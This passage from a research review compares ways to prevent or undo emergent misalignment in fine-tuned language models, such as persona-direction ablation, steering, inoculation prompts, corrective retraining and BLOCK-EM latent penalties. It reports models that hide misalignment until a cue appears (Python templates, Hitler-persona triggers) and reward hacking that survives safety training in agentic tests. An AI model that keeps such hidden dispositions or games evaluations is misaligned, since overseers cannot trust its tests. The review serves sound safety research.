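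The reduction is specific to the persona direction, but it comes from one training run per condition. It is also smaller than CAFT's reduction on the related coding model. This may be because one direction captures less of the misalignment than a set of hand-picked directions, but the experiments differ in other ways too.

The results suggest that ablating the persona direction did little more damage to the narrow task than ablating a random direction. With the persona direction ablated, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the coding skill as retained, but the figure was 27.8% for the model trained without any ablation. If these numbers are comparable, ablating even a random direction removed most of the skill.

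### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt propose that fine-tuning produces broad misalignment when strengthening an existing persona is the easiest way to reduce the loss. A model can learn to write insecure code by developing a new mechanism for that task alone, but this requires a lot of freedom to change the weights. Strengthening a persona that would plausibly write such code requires much less. Under their proposal, training will therefore strengthen the persona when weight changes are heavily restricted and develop the new mechanism when they are less restricted.

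The results with insecure code fit this. The rank of a LoRA update limits how many independent directions it can change in each matrix. Broad misalignment in the 32B model fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, gave about 0.3%. The shift in activations also pointed less and less toward the persona, with a cosine of +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

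They also measured the shortcut more directly by steering the original model slightly toward the persona and recording how the loss on insecure code changed. The slope of the loss was −0.52, so steering toward the persona made the insecure code easier to predict, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004. The model had learned the task another way, and steering toward the persona no longer helped it predict the code.

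A weak point is that the slope for secure code was −0.37, so the persona would also help the model fit harmless code. Yet training on harmless code doesn't make the model misaligned. Either the difference between −0.37 and −0.52 matters a great deal, or reducing the loss is not enough to make the model adopt a persona.

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misalignment, so this result needs a different explanation. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that openly harmful advice is already close to the broader misbehavior, so a model that learns to give it becomes misaligned even when the training method is unrestricted. To support this, they measured how much the persona still affected the loss after full fine-tuning on each of four datasets.

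| Training data | Size of the loss slope along the persona | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The order matches perfectly, but four items would match by chance one time in 24. The measurement also comes after training, so developers can't yet use it as an advance warning. The explanation depends heavily on "closeness", and Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of closeness distinguishes the datasets only weakly. They explain why full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o but not Qwen2.5-32B by supposing that insecure code is closer to misbehavior in GPT-4o, which they had no way to check. Until someone can measure closeness independently, the explanation can fit almost any combination of model and data.

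Its prediction about ablation is more testable. If the persona is only a shortcut to a task that the model could learn another way, ablating it during fine-tuning should reduce the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the task. The two experiments on insecure code roughly match this. If the persona is part of how the model fits openly harmful data, removing it should work badly, and Drake and Eberstadt warn that the model may compensate and become more misaligned. They base this warning on the run in which steering away from the persona doubled the misalignment from bad medical advice.

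Nadaf's result seems to contradict the warning, since ablation during training on openly harmful financial advice left no measurable misalignment. The difference may be that the weights can learn to cancel a fixed steering shift but not a projection, so under ablation the persona can't come back stronger in the same place. Nadaf also used LoRA, whereas the steering run trained all the weights, which gives a model more ways to compensate for the intervention. The model lost the narrow task, as the shortcut account would imply if the persona was its main means of fitting the advice.

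An experiment could settle this by ablating the persona, instead of steering away from it, during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and recording both training loss and misalignment. If misalignment stayed low and the loss still fell normally, ablation would be useful well beyond covert tasks like insecure code. If the loss stayed high, ablation would be no better for the developer than leaving the data out.

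## How well does retraining remove the same disposition?

Several remedies need no trait direction. A developer can leave out the harmful data, mix good examples into it, change the prompts that accompany it, or train the misaligned model further on good examples. These methods use ordinary training tools, so steering or ablating a trait direction is only worth the extra work if it does something they can't.

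On the standard test questions for emergent misalignment, retraining does about as well as the best internal fixes. The main doubt is whether the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

### Corrective fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on correct answers. One run used secure code, and another used good health advice, which is unrelated to the original data.

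After 30 to 35 training steps on secure code (120 to 140 examples), only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on health advice, 0.5% were still misaligned. The topic of the examples therefore made little difference to the broad misalignment, but it mattered more for the narrow task. By the end, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the model trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain come closer to reversing the harmful fine-tuning, while examples from another domain mainly stop it from generalizing.

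Corrective fine-tuning also made the latents with the most influence on misalignment less active as the misalignment score fell. In the run on health advice, the toxic persona latent's activity fell but did not return to its original level, which fits with this run having undone less of the harmful training. Retraining can therefore weaken the mechanism that an internal fix would target, even though it doesn't use internal directions.

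Subtracting the toxic persona latent worked about as well as corrective fine-tuning on a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, so neither approach is clearly better for that model. Subtraction worked less well on the model trained on bad legal information, which would have been a harder test for corrective fine-tuning too. But Wang and colleagues report corrective runs only for insecure code, which caused less misalignment than bad advice did.

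Recovery was slower on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehavior declined during corrective training, but some had not returned to normal levels after 180 steps (720 examples). Wang and colleagues also warn that their result applies to this type of emergent misalignment and doesn't show that light fine-tuning can repair every misaligned behavior.

Even so, this is a demanding standard for internal fixes. The run on health advice is especially relevant because a developer could have used the same examples without a diagnosis, knowing that something had gone wrong but not which data had caused it or which latent was involved.

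### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering but uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts, then removes it after training. When a model learns to write insecure code for users who never asked for it, one explanation that fits the data is that the assistant is malicious. But a helpful assistant would also write insecure code if the prompt asked for it, so adding the request means the data no longer favor a malicious character.

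The instruction commonly either describes a character that would behave badly, for example "You are a malicious, evil assistant," or gives a legitimate reason for the behavior, such as a security course that needs examples of vulnerable code.

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, but inoculated the model by presenting the code as a security exercise that the user had explicitly requested. On the standard questions, the broad misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 4.75% without the inoculation. With 800 answers, zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The share of coherent code also rose from 65% to 87%. When they started from the base model instead, misalignment fell from 4.3% to 1.0%.

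Fine-tuning without inoculation had also shifted the activations toward the persona direction, but with inoculation this shift was close to zero. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the persona stops being a useful shortcut once the prompt explains the insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt had also ablated the persona direction during the same kind of fine-tuning, so inoculation can be compared directly with an internal fix. Ablation left 1.6% of answers misaligned, slightly more than inoculation did. But inoculation also weakened the narrow task, cutting the insecure share of coherent code from 27.8% to 9.7%. Drake and Eberstadt describe the narrow task as retained under ablation, based on a comparison with ablating a random direction. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test general abilities beyond code.

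### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

The standard questions have little in common with the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that behave well on these questions still misbehave when the prompt shares some feature with the data. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean misbehavior that appears only with such a cue, and they found it after dilution, corrective fine-tuning and inoculation.

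The table gives some of their main results. The Python cue is a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The classroom cue surrounds each question with text about preparing materials for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution, 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | Question set at sea | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
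| Dilution, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Python | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Python | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 corrective examples | GPT-4o | Python | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Classroom | Near zero | 0.3% |

The rates differ by a factor of about a hundred, so the three remedies need separate judgments.

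#### Dilution

Dilution means mixing harmful examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples while varying the harmful share, and saw misalignment once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a smaller share of insecure code is safe.

Dubiński and colleagues, however, found misalignment that rarely appeared on the standard questions. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and trained three models for most mixtures. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the Python cue, the rate for that mixture was 25.0%, and some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure. Other coding contexts also triggered it, including a web-application template and, to a lesser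 extent, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

The cue can also be a topic. In the recipe experiment, the harmful examples were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the good examples were safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's, so that test would have missed the problem too. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

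The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, after training on a mixture that included bad security advice. The cue in that case was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner.

One possible explanation for these results is that a model can fit entirely harmful data by becoming malicious everywhere, but this would fit the ordinary conversations in a mixed dataset badly. Training on the mixture therefore favors being malicious only in the contexts where the harmful examples occur. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning changes both the model's overall tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that dilution mostly prevents the overall change. The contextual tendency is still broader than the training data, since the Python cue changes only the format of the answer and the misaligned answers are about wishes, money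 or gender roles, not code.

This may also explain why the toxic persona latent became more active when 5% of the data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still 0%. The latent may have reflected a disposition that the standard questions couldn't elicit. This link is a guess because the two experiments used different models and datasets, but a developer could test it by measuring the latent with and without a coding cue.

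#### Corrective fine-tuning, tested with a cue

The evidence against corrective fine-tuning is much weaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned versions of GPT-4o on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the misalignment rate with the Python cue was 0.41%, or about 10 of 2,400 answers. The original model's rate was 0%, so some misalignment seems to have survived, mostly on two of the eight questions.

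For comparison, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code, with no corrective training afterward, had a misalignment rate of 65% on prompts that evoked coding. They used different prompts, but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest that 10,000 corrective examples also remove nearly all of the triggered misbehavior.

That is about 80 times as many examples as OpenAI used. Triggered misalignment fell as Dubiński and colleagues added more corrective data, so a model repaired with about a hundred examples probably has more of it left. OpenAI's main test had no coding cue and would have missed this remaining misalignment. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after up to 43,000 corrective examples, and with corrective data from another source. A model retrained on a few hundred examples may therefore pass the standard test without being repaired.

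#### Inoculation, tested with a cue

The problem is easier to foresee with inoculation. The harmful behavior appears in training only with the inoculation prompt, so the model can learn to misbehave whenever that prompt appears. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts much less similar to the inoculation prompt can also trigger the misbehavior.

Researchers fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." With no system prompt, the models behaved well on the standard questions. But harmless system prompts, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking", brought back substantial misalignment. The highest rates came from prompts that encouraged political incorrectness. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not misbehave under these prompts. The misalignment may have returned partly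 because every training example had a system prompt, so adding any system prompt made the test more like the training.

The classroom results in the table come from the dataset that Betley and colleagues used to show that training on insecure code causes little misalignment when users request the code for teaching. In GPT-4.1, that conclusion holds only for prompts that don't resemble the training data. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment when given the same classroom cue.

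The 0.0% in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment may therefore miss conditional misalignment, because they also presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise and their test questions didn't refer to code or teaching. GPT-4o's rate of 0.3% shows that this kind of misalignment can be very small. Qwen2.5-32B might also have little of it, but the standard questions can't show whether it does.

The most extreme result comes from training on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction, and GPT-4.1 models trained on this data claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Nine of the ten resulting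 models almost never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt. The analysis excludes the tenth, in which inoculation failed. With the inoculation prompt restored, the nine claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Models trained without inoculation never did so under that prompt, so inoculation had created a new trigger.

Related prompts had less predictable effects. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the Hitler persona in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. But the same prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so this result is poor evidence that inoculation caused the problem. With a different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, only that prompt and paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

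These tests are hard to use in general because a developer has to guess the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues could do so because they had chosen the harmful data, but a developer who hasn't noticed the harmful examples in their data doesn't know which contexts to test. Dubiński and colleagues did not apply these tests to any internal fix, and Nadaf's attempt to bring back the persona with a prompt after a weight edit was inconclusive.

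### Safeguards side by side

Retraining is hard to compare with internal fixes because experiments test them on different models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared several safeguards on the same models and data. Each safeguard is meant to let a customer fine-tune a model on possibly harmful examples without making it broadly misaligned.

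- **Preventative steering**, here with the persona vector for evil, is the only internal fix in the comparison.
- **An activation penalty**, called LDIFS, discourages the model's activations from moving away from those of the original model. It acts on the internals but isn't aimed at any trait direction.
- **A KL penalty** discourages the model's predictions from moving away from the original model's. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.
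- **Inoculation** uses the "malicious, evil assistant" system prompt.
- **Interleaving** mixes in ordinary helpful examples, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the examples for interleaving. They scored each candidate by how much harder its answer is for misaligned models to predict than for the aligned model:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

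The small constant ε keeps very low losses from producing extreme scores. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A malicious character would be least likely to write the highest-scoring examples, so these should be the most effective at making such a character a poor fit for the data. Many were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the harmful dataset under test.

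Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on four datasets: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over all four. The last column is the share of misaligned answers on the training topic, which shows how much of the narrow task the model learned.

| Safeguard | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Misaligned on the training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
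| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering and interleaving with chosen examples removed nearly all of the broad misalignment. The difference between them is too small to be meaningful with only one run per dataset. Steering left far fewer incoherent answers, while interleaving preserved the narrow task. The activation penalty had almost no effect in any column, which suggests that it barely constrained training at the chosen strength.

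Inoculation did much worse here than in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. Model size is one likely reason, since Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation worked well in Qwen2.5-32B, but the prompt wording and training data also differed.

The average for preventative steering combines datasets with different results. On insecure code, the steered model learned the narrow task about as well as the ordinary one (51.3% compared with 51.6%), and only 0.1% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. On legal advice, it learned much less of the narrow task (3.9% compared with 22.7%). Similarly, models trained with ablation learned the narrow task better for code in kh4dien and colleagues' experiments than for reckless advice in Nadaf's.

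Interleaving didn't have this problem. With chosen examples, the model trained on legal advice gave misaligned answers to 0.8% of unrelated questions and 21.7% of legal ones. So a model can give harmful advice with little broad misalignment, which counts against the idea that the two always express one disposition. But the result would look the same if the model were conditionally misaligned, with the harmful character confined to legal questions.

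#### Costs on harmless tasks

A safeguard that a provider applies to every customer also has to work when the data is harmless. Kaczér and colleagues tested three harmless tasks. In one, the model simplified algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. In another, it answered questions in Faroese. In the third, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned through reinforcement learning to solve math problems.

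| Training | Swapped operators, easiest version | Faroese questions | Math by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary training | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. The original model assigns high probability to answers that treat a plus sign as addition, so learning the new meaning requires a large change in its predictions, which the penalty discourages. Faroese also began at 0%, but the penalty did no harm there, perhaps because the original model had no confident wrong answer for training to overcome. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with real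 tasks.

Preventative steering did no harm when the model imitated fixed answers, but it failed in reinforcement learning. At the strength used in the other experiments, accuracy ended 28 points below the untrained model's, and at a fifth of that strength, training brought no improvement. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, and steering can make those answers worse. The vector's evil content is probably not the main cause, because an inoculation prompt that asks for an evil assistant did no damage. A large constant shift in the activations may make math problems harder to solve, or what the model learns under the shift may not carry over once the shift is removed.

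Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving for a provider that needs one default safeguard, and these results support that choice. Interleaving adds about 5% more training, plus a single pass with each model to score the candidate examples. Computing the vector for preventative steering takes less than one hour on a graphics processor.

However, interleaving is a form of dilution, as Dubiński and colleagues point out. Their mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations is close to the proportions Kaczér and colleagues used. GPT-4o looked well aligned after that training but gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time with the Python cue. Carefully chosen examples might do better than random ones, but the side-by-side comparison used only standard questions for broad misalignment. Its ranking could change if the test included cues from the training data, and so could the low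 score for preventative steering.

### What developers use

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation, a retraining method, had reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setup, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. The original problem in that setup was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored.

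Standard tests can make retraining look more effective than it is. In the same Anthropic research, a model learned to reward hack and then received further safety training on ordinary conversations. It no longer appeared misaligned in conversational tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which it carried out tasks on its own.

Dubiński and colleagues investigated why inoculation had worked better for Anthropic than in most of their own experiments. One difference is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, while their models had mostly imitated answers from elsewhere. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers, and tested it on the standard questions with that prompt in place. The misalignment rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training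 answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, neither a harmless variant of the prompt nor one with the opposite meaning caused misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning. This is probably because the reasoning often includes the harmless motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer, which reinforces the inoculation prompt. These experiments imitate parts of Anthropic's setup without reinforcement learning, so they make Anthropic's better results plausible but don't confirm them.

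Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also suggest that developers prioritize checking the correctness of data used near the end of training, since a small amount of later data can make a model's character better or worse.

Dubiński and colleagues left preventative steering and KL penalties out of their tests for conditional misalignment because they believe neither is commonly used to turn a pretrained model into a commercial product. This is their impression of the industry, not the result of a survey.

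## Do internal fixes last longer than retraining?

A fix that works when a developer first tests it may not keep working. The model may go through more fine-tuning or meet prompts unlike the test questions, and a new version that needs the same repair will eventually replace it. Four tests cover most of what a developer would want to know:

- More training: does the disposition come back if training continues?
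- Unfamiliar contexts: does it appear when prompts differ from the ones the developer tested?
- Re-injection: if someone adds the trait direction back to the activations, does the repaired model need a stronger push than the unrepaired one before it misbehaves?
- A later model: does the same direction, edit or set of examples also work on a later version of the model?

No published study appears to have run these tests on both an internal fix and retraining in the same model, so any comparison has to rely on separate experiments.

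### The argument from mechanism, and the reply

Training on good examples makes the model answer those examples well, but different internal changes could produce that result. The model might lose the disposition altogether, or it might keep the disposition and stop expressing it only in contexts like the examples, which is how conditional misalignment arises. If every harmful answer depends on one internal mechanism, disabling that mechanism should prevent them all, including those in contexts nobody thought to test.

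Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, made a version of this argument about facts. When a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, certain MLP layers look up the sport and write it to the residual stream. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Editing the later components can block answers to one kind of question but leave the fact in the stream, where a differently worded question may still retrieve it. Editing the lookup layers should keep the fact out of the stream.

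But a network can represent the same trait in several ways. Suppose that two directions contribute amounts a and b to a model's malice, and that the model fits the harmful data best when a + b = 3. If a fix holds b at 0, training can still fit the data by raising a to 3. There is some evidence that real models do this. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the persona vector for evil, the model became almost as evil as before. Nadaf also notes that in the work that introduced persona vectors, a model penalized for moving along a trait direction during training learned the trait along other directions.

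In this simple model, retraining acts on the sum a + b, but only in the contexts its examples cover, while an internal fix acts only on b in every context. Which lasts longer depends on whether the examples missed an important context or the fix missed an important direction.

### How BLOCK-EM works

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of whether training can bypass an internal fix. Its method lets a model learn from harmful data but penalizes changes that strengthen the latents driving broad misalignment.

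They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. To find the latents, they used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on the output of layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. The selection adapted the method that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, and had three stages:

- They ran the original model and a misaligned version on the same 44 prompts, and kept the 250 latents whose average activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
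- They steered with each of these 500 latents at a fixed strength, to see whether it could make the original model misaligned and whether the opposite push could repair the misaligned one. This left a shortlist of at most 80.
- For each latent on the shortlist, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They discarded any latent that could not both cause and reduce misalignment, and kept the 20 that reduced it most.

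They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. Let z be a latent's activity in the model during training, and z₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. For each token of the answer, the penalty is

sum over latents that rose of max(0, z − z₀)² + sum over latents that fell of max(0, z₀ − z)²

and training minimizes the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λ times the average penalty. For example, suppose that a latent that rose in the misaligned model has activity 2 in the original. The penalty is 0 if its activity during training is 1 or 2, but 1 if its activity is 3 and 9 if its activity is 5. The penalty is one-sided, so it discourages only movement toward misalignment. Unlike ablation, it lets the model go on using these latents as much as it did originally.

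### How much it prevented

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts that had not been used to choose the latents. Two judge models graded each answer for severity from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice gave a misalignment rate of 40%. A penalty with λ = 1,000 lowered it to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, and λ = 100,000 lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

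Much of the incoherence seems to come from the later layers. The penalty at layer 20 affects only the weights up to that layer, so layers 21 to 32 can still adapt to the harmful data in other ways. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its ordinary level.

The latents found with financial advice also worked on other training data, including bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars, as well as code with security flaws. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B also reduced misalignment substantially.

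The abstract of *BLOCK-EM* gives a reduction of up to 95% in the published paper and up to 97% on the conference website. The paper is also inconsistent about a larger set of 42 latents at one penalty strength, reporting 95.1% in one place and 97% in another. The slightly lower figure of 93% is a better guide because it comes from the main set of latents.

The controls support the choice of latents. Penalizing 20 random latents had no effect, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had shifted most worked only partially. Penalizing the chosen latents in randomly swapped directions also weakened the effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The last three latents added to reach 13 had little effect on their own, so the drop came from blocking enough latents together. Several latents therefore seem able to support the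 same misbehavior, which fits the reply to the argument from mechanism.

BLOCK-EM also gave a better balance between keeping misalignment low and retaining the narrow task than inoculation, preventative steering, a KL penalty or steering at inference time. These comparisons used a single pass over the data and left out corrective fine-tuning and interleaving, the forms of retraining that did best in earlier experiments.

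### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With a penalty weight of λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes.

The 93% prevention figure can't be compared directly with the almost complete lack of prevention in the longer runs, which used a penalty less than a quarter as strong and a constant learning rate instead of one that declined to zero. But misalignment rose over the course of training at every penalty strength shown, so the trend doesn't depend on comparing the two experiments.

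The penalty itself stayed near zero throughout, which means that the blocked latents had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for how the misalignment could have returned without them:

- The latents had changed meaning during training, so blocking them no longer blocked the same concepts.
- The first 20 layers had learned to represent misalignment along directions that the 20 latents don't cover.
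- The later layers had learned to produce misaligned answers from a healthy activation at layer 20.

They consider the change of meaning unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations accurately. This is weak evidence, since an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if some of its latents now play a different role in the model.

The evidence against the later layers is better. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so changes there weren't necessary. They also used activation patching: at every step of generation, they replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for the same text. This eliminated the misalignment, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their altered weights, so those weights couldn't produce the misbehavior from the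 original model's activations.

In another version, they patched only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or any later layer, which again suggests that the misalignment had formed in layers before the penalty. Neither patching experiment identifies the directions involved, because each replaces a whole activation.

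To look for those directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned. They scored each latent by how much misalignment it could add to the original model plus how much it could remove from the misaligned one. The 20 best new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original 20. Training with a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower at every stage than training with the original 20, but did not fully prevent its return.

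A developer could keep repeating this search and adding latents to the penalty, but each round requires a misaligned model to study, and the larger sets of latents tended to interfere with the narrow task.

### Does ablation hold up better?

Nadaf's ablation during fine-tuning, by contrast, still worked in a second pass over the data, possibly because ablation is a harder constraint. The model can trade off a penalty against a lower training loss, but it can't recover a component that the projection removes every time. Nadaf also ablated at three layers, while BLOCK-EM penalized latents at one.

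A less encouraging explanation is that training put little pressure on Nadaf's model to become misaligned through other directions, because the model lost the narrow task and may have learned little from the data. BLOCK-EM's models kept giving bad advice, and the training that maintained this behavior could also have strengthened other misaligned directions. The two studies used different models and different fixes, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A fairer test would apply ablation and the penalty to the same latents in two copies of one model, provided that both copies learned the narrow task.

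Both studies kept the fix active during the second pass, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer removed the projection or penalty after training and released the weights to someone who trained them again. This is a realistic risk for an open-weight model.

### Retraining does not make a model immune

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining holds up under further harmful training. They misaligned models by narrow fine-tuning, realigned them with good examples, then tried to misalign them again. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, and the models then resisted further harmful training. This apparent resistance depended largely on a difference in length between the answers used for training. When the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, the models could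 be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

Corrective fine-tuning doesn't protect a model from further harmful data. But resisting such data is a demanding standard, since the same data would also misalign a model that had never been misaligned. A better measure of durability would be whether the repaired model becomes misaligned faster than the original did. If it does, the repair probably left part of the disposition in place.

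Rao and colleagues also take their results to suggest that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect superficial features of the data. Nadaf disputes how broadly this applies, because the difference in length was in the good answers that Rao and colleagues generated for realignment, not in the harmful datasets that other researchers use. If Nadaf is right, the correction removes the apparent immunity but does not explain the original misalignment.

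### Evidence from machine unlearning

Researchers who study machine unlearning, or how to make a model forget particular information, have tested durability more directly. In a standard test, called relearning, they train the model again on some of the forgotten material and measure how quickly the rest returns.

Early results favored editing the mechanism directly. In 2024, Guo and colleagues edited facts about athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing either the lookup layers, components chosen for their effect on the output, or the whole model. They then retrained each edited model on half of the altered facts and tested it on the other half. Models with edited lookup layers relearned more slowly or not at all, and their edits also held up better when multiple-choice questions replaced the original prompts. Choosing components by their effect on the output often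 did no better than editing the whole model. Later research has examined whether such methods find the right location at all, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Researchers usually can't check this because they don't know where a model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by controlling where the facts were stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on a group's text could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group, so the researchers knew where each person's details were stored.

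Current unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks to recover the details often succeeded. When the researchers supplied the correct location, even a simple method erased the details and withstood those attacks. The argument from mechanism therefore seems right as long as the developer finds the correct location, which existing methods generally fail to do. Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier findings that an edit's success doesn't depend on whether it targets the weights a localization method selects.

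Acting on a model's internals isn't enough to make a fix last either. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of removing a body of knowledge. One was RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic. Another confined the knowledge to designated weights during pretraining, then deleted those weights. They then trained each model on data, half of which covered the unwanted topic.

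| Method | Steps needed to relearn the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Knowledge confined during pretraining, then deleted | 350 |
| Strict filtering of the pretraining data | 350 |

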